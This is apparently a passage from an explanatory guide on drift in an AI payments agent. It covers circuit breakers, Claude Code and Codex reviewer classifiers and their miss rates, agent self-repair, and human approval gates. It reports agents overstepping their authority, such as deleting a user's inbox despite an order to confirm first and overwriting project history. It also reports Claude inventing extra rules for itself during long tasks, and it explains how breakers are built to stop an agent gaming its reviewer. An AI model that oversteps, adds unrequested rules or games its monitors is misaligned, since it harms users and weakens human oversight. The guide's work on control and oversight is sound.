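Carrying on is cheapest if a miss costs less than 2,600 euros, because preventing 7.5 misses costs more than the misses do. Stopping is cheapest if a miss costs more than 39,000 euros, because even the remaining half a miss a day costs more than preventing it. Between those values, the company should hold the new format. The range is wide, so a rough estimate of the cost of a miss is usually enough.

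For sanctions, the formula is useful only for choosing among restrictions, because the law doesn't let a company keep paying sanctioned firms on the grounds that stopping would cost more. But it can be reasonable to let an agent that approves small refunds keep running for a day while engineers investigate.

The company also has to decide before it is sure whether the agent has drifted. Let q be the probability that it has. Carrying on costs 40,800 × q + 5,800 × (1 − q) on average. Holding the new format costs 22,800 whether or not the agent has drifted, so it is cheaper than carrying on if q is above about 49%. A full stop costs 39,800 either way, so it is cheaper than carrying on only if q is above 97%.

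Seeded cases can supply that confidence quickly. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a new format has broken the agent, and that a broken agent would miss 75% of bad requests instead of 5%. If the agent then misses at least three of five seeded cases, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is broken to about 89%. That justifies holding the new format, but not stopping the agent entirely.

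The engineer on duty should be free to order the narrow hold without asking anyone. An hour of holding on a false alarm costs about 700 euros, while waiting an hour for permission when the alarm is real costs about 750, and that loss may include a payment nobody can recover. Lifting a restriction should need more authority than imposing one, because lifting it too early brings the misses back.

Each hold costs a flat 10 euros only while staff keep up with the reviews. If they fall behind, a safe mode that is affordable for an afternoon can become the most expensive option by the end of the week. For example, if staff can review 500 requests a day and the new mode sends them about 2,050, the queue grows by about 1,550 a day. After three days it contains more than nine days' work, and customers are waiting for wages and rent.

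### Failing open and failing closed

The company chooses those five modes deliberately, but part of the software can also fail without warning. Software that lets requests through when this happens fails open, and software that stops them fails closed. A payments agent should normally fail closed, but a program that decides whether a patient's alarm reaches a nurse should fail open.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex blocks an action when it can't build the prompt for its reviewing model, start the review or read the answer. It also blocks the action if the review times out, but tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

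Claude Code's response depends on how its classifier fails, according to Anthropic's *Error reference* as of May 2026. If the classifier is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer, the action does not run. If the conversation has become too long for the classifier, retrying can't help, so Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if there is no user to ask. Reading files and editing files in the working directory skip the classifier, so these failures don't block them.

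Companies often choose a failure behaviour without realising it, by the way they write a rule. Consider two versions of a rule for a similarity score:

- Hold the payment if the score is 85 or more; otherwise pay.
- Pay if the score is below 85; otherwise hold.

The two rules give the same result whenever there is a score. But many programs treat a comparison with a missing value as false, so if the name-matching program fails and returns no score, the first rule releases the payment and the second holds it. Replacing the missing score with zero makes both rules release the payment, whereas at Cloudflare, scores of zero blocked real visitors.

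The payments agent's original fault is also an accidental case of failing open, because its rule treats a missing address the same as two addresses that differ.

Suppose the company had told the agent to hold any payment with a similar name and no address. In the earlier audit example, the agent approves 200 payees a day whose names resemble a listed one. If the innocent ones are evenly split between the formats, about 96 are in the new format. The agent would have held those 96 along with the 7.5 bad payments that it now approves. The daily loss would be:

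0.5 × 5,000 + 176 × 10 = 4,260

This is less than a fifth of the cost of holding all traffic in the new format. It is even below the normal daily loss, because staff would also catch the misses the agent used to make in that part of the traffic, which averaged one every two days.

Held requests would also have risen from about 99 to about 196 on the first day, far above the control chart's upper limit of 129. Staff would have complained about the extra work, and somebody would have looked for the reason.

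This protection works only where a value is missing, so it would not catch a form that fills the address field with the accountant's address.

### Circuit breakers in Claude Code and Codex

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically switches an agent to a safe mode when a count or rate passes a limit. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both have one. In Auto-review, a second agent reviews actions that cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the limits for Codex.

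| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| Count in a row returns to zero after | Any allowed action | Any result other than a refusal |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions | Codex warns the user and ends the current turn |

A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Claude Code users can't change the limits. Auto mode switches back on when they approve the next action that Claude Code asks about.

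The way these limits work can change between versions. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a run with no user to ask as ending when it reached the limit. In the September 2026 documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, so a company that relied on a runaway job ending by itself would now find it still running. The Codex limits are from May 2026 and may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, according to a footnote by Anthropic. Anyone who depends on such a limit should trigger it deliberately after each update to check what happens.

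Anthropic describes its breaker as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for OpenAI's breaker, saying that stopping after repeated refusals makes Codex less likely to game its reviewer. In both cases the designers assume that the reviewer is right and the agent is misbehaving.

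With drift, the reviewer is wrong, and a breaker that counts refusals can detect only one direction of error. If the classifier starts refusing legitimate actions, refusals pile up and the breaker trips. If it starts approving bad ones, there are fewer refusals than before. Let p be the probability that a review ends in a refusal. If reviews are independent, then:

average number of reviews until three refusals in a row = (1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

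In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests, a refusal rate of about 1%. At that rate, three refusals in a row would occur by chance about once in a million reviews. They would occur about every 14 reviews if the refusal rate were 50%, and about once in eight million if drift halved it to 0.5%. Real refusals cluster because an agent tends to retry a blocked action, which is the behaviour these breakers are meant to catch.

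Suppose the payments company copied the rule and stopped its agent after three holds in a row. Before the change, the agent held 99 of 4,000 requests, so the breaker would trip by chance about every 17 days. After the change, it holds 92, so the drift would make the breaker trip less often, about every 21 days.

Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found signs of the same weakness. In most of them, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reworded request form that begins "As confirmed" would cause this kind of error on every payment, and counting refusals would not reveal it because there would be none.

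A breaker for drift has to count something else. The simplest choice is misses on seeded cases. If the agent misses three of five in the new format, the system holds items in that format. An exposure cap can work before anyone has prepared seeded cases. The company could allow, say, 100 approvals in any untested layout, then hold the rest until somebody tests the agent on it. In the payments example, about 0.4 bad payments would get through on average before the cap took effect, however long the fault stayed hidden.

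Some limits should not depend on the classifier. In every mode, Claude Code refuses certain deletions in Windows PowerShell, such as those of system folders, and it doesn't consult the classifier first. The payments company could require a person to approve any payment above 50,000 euros, whatever the agent decides. This wouldn't reduce the number of misses much if most payments are small, but it would limit the damage from the worst one.

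The payments agent also needs a different rule for leaving safe mode. In Claude Code, one user approval is enough to resume auto mode, which is reasonable when a developer is watching a single task. But one correct payment is almost no evidence about a miss rate, so approving it should not restore the payments agent's full powers.

### AIR: letting the agent handle its own incidents

People take time to respond to a breaker, and some researchers want the agent to handle more of the response itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent detects, contains and repairs its own incidents, then writes a rule to prevent similar ones.

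Developers first write response rules in plain language. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, the condition to check and the remedy. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The condition is that a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed.

In AIR, the agent checks the relevant rules against the current state of its environment and its recent actions after each tool call. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and ends the task. It then writes a guardrail rule that describes the risky plan, and AIR checks future plans against that rule before the agent acts.

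Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three types of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents dangerous tasks and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response was adequate. The totals below sum their results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
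|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 that were repairable | 535 |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

All the rates are above 90%, but the repair rate for the code agent excludes most of its incidents. In 18 of the 25 risk categories, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, Xiao and colleagues treated the harm as irreversible and did not attempt a repair. Those categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents, and for them AIR could only try to prevent a recurrence.

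AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or around 140 false alarms a day for the payments company. The checks also lengthened safe tasks, from an average of 27 seconds to 40 in the simulated home and from 65 to 91 in the browser, increases of about 48% and 40%.

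The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of each danger, so the experiment shows how well an agent recognises hazards already described to it. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85% to 96%. Some of its rules covered only the example it had seen, such as a metal fork in a microwave, and others prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file.

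Relying on the agent to catch and undo its own mistakes is less reliable under drift, because the agent that made the wrong decision also judges whether it was wrong. Suppose the payments company requires the agent to check after every payment whether the payee is on the sanctions list and, if so, try to recall the money. If the check caught 95% of misses independently of the first decision, it would find 7.6 of the eight a day. But the agent would use the same incomplete prompt both times, so the check would not be independent and would fail to detect the 7.5 misses in the new format.

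AIR lets the agent inspect its surroundings again, so a rule could require it to reread the original payment message. That check would probably find the address, but the benefit would come from the new evidence. AIR also checks after the action, when the money may already be gone. A simple program that compares the message with the prompt would find the same fault in milliseconds, before the payment goes out.

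The last stage can make drift worse. If an agent overlooks its misses, it never writes a guardrail rule against them. An agent that has drifted towards false holds may treat legitimate payments as incidents, recall them and write a rule that blocks similar ones. Even after an engineer repairs the original fault, that rule would keep causing false holds until someone deleted it.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. They suggest that the agent report its confidence and send doubtful cases to a person. That would help with difficult cases, but not with the payments agent's confident misses.

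The company could still use AIR's response component. Failed seeded cases or a disagreement with an independent matching program would trigger it. The agent would then only collect the affected requests, quarantine them and notify the engineer on duty. If the alarm proved false, staff could release the whole queue.

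## Human approval gates and how much they catch

Most safe modes end at a human approval gate, where a payment waits until a person reviews it and decides whether it may go out. In two experiments from August 2026, people at such gates stopped 14% of the actions they should have refused in one and 60% in the other. Yet companies tend to treat the gate as the safe option once they stop trusting the agent, and the loss figures above assumed that staff make no mistakes.

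### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a name, an amount and the question "Allow this payment?" has to guess whether to approve it. Approval prompts in coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let every action through without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains.

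*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The command runs a file that differs between the two projects, so a reviewer can't tell from the command alone what it will delete. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment, then gives a reviewing model a short report of the files that changed, the protected data that the command read and the connections it attempted. If the model refuses, Caper undoes everything. In tests where a tool hid the harm, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. The reviewer was a model, but a person who saw only the command would also lack the information in Caper's report.

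For a payment, the equivalent is to show the instruction exactly as the bank will receive it. The reviewer also needs the original message and the sanctions entry that the name resembles, with each field marked as matching, different or missing. If the company built this screen from the payments agent's prompt, the reviewer would see a similar name and no address, and might well approve the payment.

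*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes four principles for approval screens: restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action, show the combined consequence, and make every claim checkable. If somebody changes the account number after a reviewer approves a payment, the approval should lapse. A payment of 9,000 euros may look fine on its own, so the screen should show when it is the sixth that day to the same new payee.

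### Where the gate belongs

Telling an agent to ask before acting does not create an approval gate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Many developers write security rules into the instruction file that Claude Code reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such rules with the product's enforceable controls. An automatic classifier estimated that 16.6% of the rules had an enforceable equivalent, and human checks showed that this estimate was too high. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't inspect the content of a file, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets".

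The payments company has an easier task because all its money leaves through the bank connection. The payment system can block any payment that lacks an approval record, and the company can deny the agent the credentials to create one. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, describes one way to do this. The workflow issues a token and pauses. A separate program shows the case to a reviewer, then returns the token with the answer. Only that program holds the credentials to resume the workflow. It also logs who decided, when the request arrived and when the answer came.

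The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. AWS lists a missing time limit as a common mistake, because without one the work can stall indefinitely. When the limit passes, the request should go to another reviewer or a manager, and if they don't answer either, the usual fallback is to block it. Instant payments can't wait for these steps, but for slower ones the payments company might give the first reviewer two hours and the head of payments the rest of the day, then refuse the payment and tell the customer.

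### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The largest test of a human approval gate comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to it. In August 2026 the company made auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, the default on most Claude Code plans and published its evidence for the decision. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

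Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users could also have a high approval rate, because most prompts are harmless. Someone who checked the payments agent's approval requests perfectly would accept 99.8% of them. But nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run practically any shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Researchers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people get so many prompts that they stop reading them.

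To measure the effect, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

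| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. So when Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated refusals, it relies on human review, which caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier in this test.

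The table also suggests that people will catch little of what a model misses. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

These results may not carry over to other gates. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and developers protecting a live database may read more carefully. Each person saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Spotting a dangerous coding command is also a different skill from comparing names. Anthropic benefits commercially from the result. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that the classifier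 still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random and a model graded the sessions.

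Yan's experiment produced a much higher catch rate. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to approve every action refused 60% of those seven. But they saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. The results also varied by action, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport and 21% letting it post publicly that they were travelling. A company therefore has to measure its own gate's catch rate instead of relying on a figure from someone else's.

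### How Claude Code's classifier works

Claude Code does not send file reads, edits inside the project folder, or actions covered by a narrow user-written rule to the classifier. It sends other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

In an earlier article, Anthropic explained that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second examines the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions. They don't receive the agent's explanations, because these might lead the classifier to a bad decision, or the results of earlier actions, because these may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without those results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name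 of a job it is trying to cancel.

Anthropic measured false holds on 10,000 everyday actions by its employees and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

| | False holds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false holds but lets through more dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

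*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 that reached it, the classifier missed 70% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the good ones. The researchers don't dispute Anthropic's figure of 17% and attribute the difference to their harder requests.

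Anthropic has since worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Across these tests, versions of the same system missed 7% to 81% of bad actions, depending largely on the cases tested.

### Reviewing 4,000 payments a day

Suppose the payments company finds that its agent is missing eight of the 20 bad requests a day, switches it off and has staff review everything. At three minutes each, the day's 4,000 requests take 200 hours, or a full working day for 25 people. Each person reads 160 requests, of which, on average, fewer than one is bad.

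Alternatively, the company can keep the agent running and have staff check only the payments it approves. That saves just five hours a day, because the agent approves almost everything. The table applies the catch rates from the two experiments to both arrangements.

| Share of bad requests that staff catch | Misses if staff replace the agent | Misses if staff check its approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 19 | 7.6 |
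| 13.6% (all Anthropic's testers) | 17 | 7 |
| 60% (Yan's participants) | 8 | 3 |

This is only an illustration. Trained staff who spend three minutes on each payment should do better than testers clicking through coding prompts, but they would have to catch 60% of the bad requests to match the drifted agent and 95% to match the agent before the change.

The last column also assumes that staff never release any of the 12 bad payments a day that the agent correctly holds. At the testers' catch rate, they would release about ten of them. Bad payments are much more common among held payments, at about one in eight, so staff should be more alert there, but reviewers can still dismiss correct alerts repeatedly.

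OFAC (2021) describes such a case at TD Bank. A woman who had been on the US sanctions list since 2013 opened two accounts in February 2016. The bank's records lacked her middle name, but her first name, last name and date of birth matched the list, and the screening program raised an alert the next day. The reviewer dismissed it, citing "no match on full name DOB and geographical location". Staff dismissed three more alerts over the next four years for similar reasons. The reviewer of the fifth alert, in February 2020, recognised the match, and the bank blocked the accounts. The bank's fraud team, not knowing why the accounts were blocked, then credited one of them, which reopened it for a few days.

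OFAC counted 145 apparent violations, and the bank paid $9,766 to settle this part of the case. The bank's procedures required staff to escalate an alert if the first name, last name and any other detail matched. A program could have enforced that rule by removing the option to dismiss such an alert. Afterwards, the bank set out explicit steps for handling alerts, in order, with examples of name matches that allow for missing middle names, and gave staff more training.

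### Rare cases and persuasive advice

Even careful people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists and airport screeners. The main explanation is that people who rarely find a target start to require more evidence before reporting one. At the payments company, only 0.5% of requests are bad.

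Feedback can make this worse, because reviewers who keep hearing that they were right to pass harmless cases learn how rare the targets are and become even less inclined to report one. Most of this research involves searching images, so the size of the effect may differ for payments. Caruso and colleagues cite one experiment that is closer to name screening, in which people comparing unfamiliar faces missed more of the rare mismatches, but only if they received feedback on their accuracy.

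An agent's recommendation can also mislead a reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Reviewers of an agent that worked well for months before drifting have had far longer to develop that trust.

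In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and that half rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68% compared with 66%, but more of their errors came from accepting wrong figures. At a payments company, approving a bad payment does far more damage than holding a good one, so holding a payment should take no more clicks than approving it.

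A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits but only 31% of those that broke the definitions participants had to apply. A missing address is probably closer to the second kind of error, because the reviewer has to know that an empty field is not evidence that two firms are different.

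### Fewer decisions, chosen by fixed rules

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. But they may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving whole plans and using sandboxes as ways to interrupt users less. By Anthropic's count, sandboxes cut the number of permission prompts by 84%.

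Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. Some of Yan's participants wrote standing rules for four kinds of action and received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked about every action. They set 81% of their rules to "ask" but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The experiment can't show why, partly because the groups saw different sets of prompts.

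For drift, the most useful large decision for a person to approve is whether the agent may handle structured addresses. An engineer who read ten finished prompts in the new format would find that none contained an address. Reading them takes half an hour, whereas checking a day's 2,000 payments in that format takes 100 hours.

Fixed rules can then decide which individual payments need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests applying the rules that forbid an action first, then the rules that allow one, and sending whatever remains to a person. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. AWS advises against letting a language model set the risk level on its own, because a malicious request could cause it to rate the risk too low. Drift is another reason for this advice, since an agent that misreads its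 inputs can't reliably identify which of its decisions need checking.

| Rule, in order | What happens |
|---|---|
| The name is identical to one on the sanctions list | Hold |
| The payee and account are known, the amount is under 50,000 euros, the layout has passed testing, and the name resembles no listed name | The agent decides |
| Anything else | A person decides |

Until the new format has passed testing, the last rule would send all 2,000 payments in it to staff. This is the same narrow hold as in the safe mode, but it starts without waiting for an alarm. After testing, most of the remaining work comes from the 200 or so approved payees a day whose names resemble a listed one. Reviewing those takes ten hours instead of 195. If drift still gets through, all eight misses are in that group, so bad payments make up 4% of the queue instead of 0.2% and should be easier to notice.

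Reviewers may want to give a regular supplier standing approval. AWS recommends limiting this approval to specific details, such as one account number, and making sure the company can revoke it.

### Testing and supporting the reviewers

A company can slip seeded cases into a reviewer's queue just as it does into the agent's traffic. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays with a known T and told the students afterwards whether they had found it, the students found more of the real targets and false alarms did not increase. Further experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit was largely limited to similar targets. Airports similarly project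 images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

Five seeded payments a day would take each reviewer 15 minutes. After 20 working days, the company would have 100 results per reviewer. If a reviewer caught 80 of the 100 seeded payments, their true catch rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The approval rate can't show this, because careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly everything. The seeded payments should include missing addresses and unfamiliar transliterations, since a reviewer who sees only swapped letters may get better at spotting only those.

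Hiding the agent's recommendation is another option, but the evidence for it is mixed. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation required less evidence before answering yes, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as people with no AI help. Overall accuracy didn't differ, and the evidence-only group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the recommendation-only group.

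If the same shift occurs with payments, its effect will depend on how the question is worded. Saying yes too easily to "May this be paid?" causes misses, while saying yes too easily to "Is this the listed firm?" causes false holds. The second wording is probably safer, though Benk and Miller did not test it. The company could limit hiding the agent's answer to the 200 payees with similar names. If reviewing them took 68% longer, as in the experiment, it would take about 17 hours a day instead of ten.

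Two reviewers who each catch 60% of bad payments would together catch 84% if their errors were independent. They will probably catch fewer if both see the same screen with the same missing address, because they are likely to make the same mistake. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. The company might reserve second reviews for very large payments and for releasing held ones. The second reviewer should start from the original message, without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

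None of this helps if the queue is too long. Four reviewers handling the 2,050 payments a day that the narrow hold sends to staff would have less than a minute for each. The company should set a daily limit per reviewer and let the excess wait, or bring in more staff. None of these experiments tested such a limit. The closest evidence is the drop in Anthropic's study after 50 prompts, which would take two and a half hours at three minutes each.

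### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
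- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

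The payments agent may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 14 would not apply. Even if Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A company could pass a checklist by having a stop button and a training course on automation bias, even if its reviewers caught only 14% of bad payments. Seeded cases would reveal the low catch rate within weeks and would take each reviewer 15 minutes a day.

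## Finding the cause, repairing the agent and returning it to service

While staff review the payments on hold, engineers can look for the fault. If they edit the prompt without first saving the agent's current state, they lose the version that made the errors and may never learn what went wrong.

### Evidence to save first

A language model may give different outputs for the same input, so engineers can't recover a lost answer by asking again. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends keeping the raw output together with the prompts and settings. For the payments agent, the engineers should save these records:

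| Record | What engineers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original payment message and finished prompt | Whether a program lost something between the two |
| Versions of the model, prompt, settings, thresholds and other software | How to rebuild the agent for tests |
| The sanctions list and any retrieved documents, as they stood that day | What information the model had |
| The model's raw output and the final decision | Whether the error came from the model or from the program that reads its answer |
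| Tool calls, with their contents and results | What the agent actually did |
| Time and request number, the same in every log | Which entries belong to the same payment |

Responders can start holding inputs in the new format while someone is still copying the records, because holding them doesn't alter the agent. Other emergency measures destroy evidence. For agents with a memory, the Coalition's framework lists resetting the memory and purging old conversations as ways to contain an incident, so responders need to copy the memory and conversations first.

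The agent's conversations can contain the cause of the drift. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic found that during long tasks Claude can make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. An engineer who cleared such a session would delete those rules, and the agent would recover without anyone knowing why.

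Storing the records is seldom difficult. If each payment produces 20 kilobytes of records, 4,000 payments a day come to 80 megabytes, or about 29 gigabytes a year. Protecting customers' privacy is harder. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault. A payments company should decide in advance who may read customers' records during an incident and how long to keep them.

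### The replay test

A replay test runs stored inputs through old and new versions of the system to find which change caused the errors. Suppose the engineers take 100 payments that the agent should hold and write each one in both address formats, keeping everything else the same. They run both sets through the current agent and a copy from before the errors began.

| Misses per 100 bad payments | Old format | New format |
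|---|---|---|
| Last month's agent | 5 | 75 |
| Today's agent | 5 | 75 |

Both versions handle the old format and fail on the new one, so the input change is responsible. Other results would point elsewhere.

| Old agent, old format | Old agent, new format | New agent, old format | New agent, new format | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 5 | 75 | The input change |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | A change to the model, prompt or other software |
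| 5 | 30 | 30 | 55 | Both, each doing harm separately |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 75 | The two in combination |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Something the engineers did not restore |

A combined fault could arise if someone rewrote the prompt to compare only the free-text address line. The new prompt would work until structured addresses arrived, which the old prompt would have handled.

The old agent with the old format is the control. It used to miss 5%, so if it now misses 40%, the engineers' copy differs from the agent they used to run. They may have restored the prompt but not the sanctions list, or the hosted model may have changed.

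Once the engineers know that the new format caused the errors, they have to find the program that fails on it. They can do this by starting the replay partway through. If they type the missing addresses into the 75 failed prompts and the model then holds 70 of those payments, the fault is in a step before the model. If the replay shows instead that a change to the system caused the errors, and eight parts have changed, they can restore four of them and see whether the errors persist. If only one part is at fault, halving the list each time finds it in three rounds.

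### Running each case more than once

Most agents choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the same input can produce different answers. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) explain that a provider processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

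This matters most for borderline payments. Suppose the agent holds a payment in 60% of runs. If engineers run it once through each of two versions that behave identically, the answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and they may blame a change that had no effect. Running each case ten times gives a usable estimate of how often the agent holds that payment. Engineers still need a varied test set, because ten runs of one payment provide no information about other payments.

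A simple way to compare versions is to count only the cases whose usual answer changed. If a change had no real effect, each of these cases would be equally likely to improve or get worse. If ten cases changed, all ten would then get worse by chance in about one comparison in 1,000 (1 in 2¹⁰). In the payments example, 70 of the 100 payments change from held to approved and none change the other way.

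Smaller effects take far more test cases to detect. Suppose a prompt edit lowers accuracy on a test from 90% to 87%. If engineers tested each version on a separate set of cases, they would need about 1,800 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### Two post-mortems from Anthropic

A post-mortem is a written account of what went wrong and why. Anthropic has published two about declines in the quality of Claude's answers, and each decline had three separate causes. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026.

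| Fault | Start | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September |
| A server setting produced stray tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
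| A caching bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| New instructions limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

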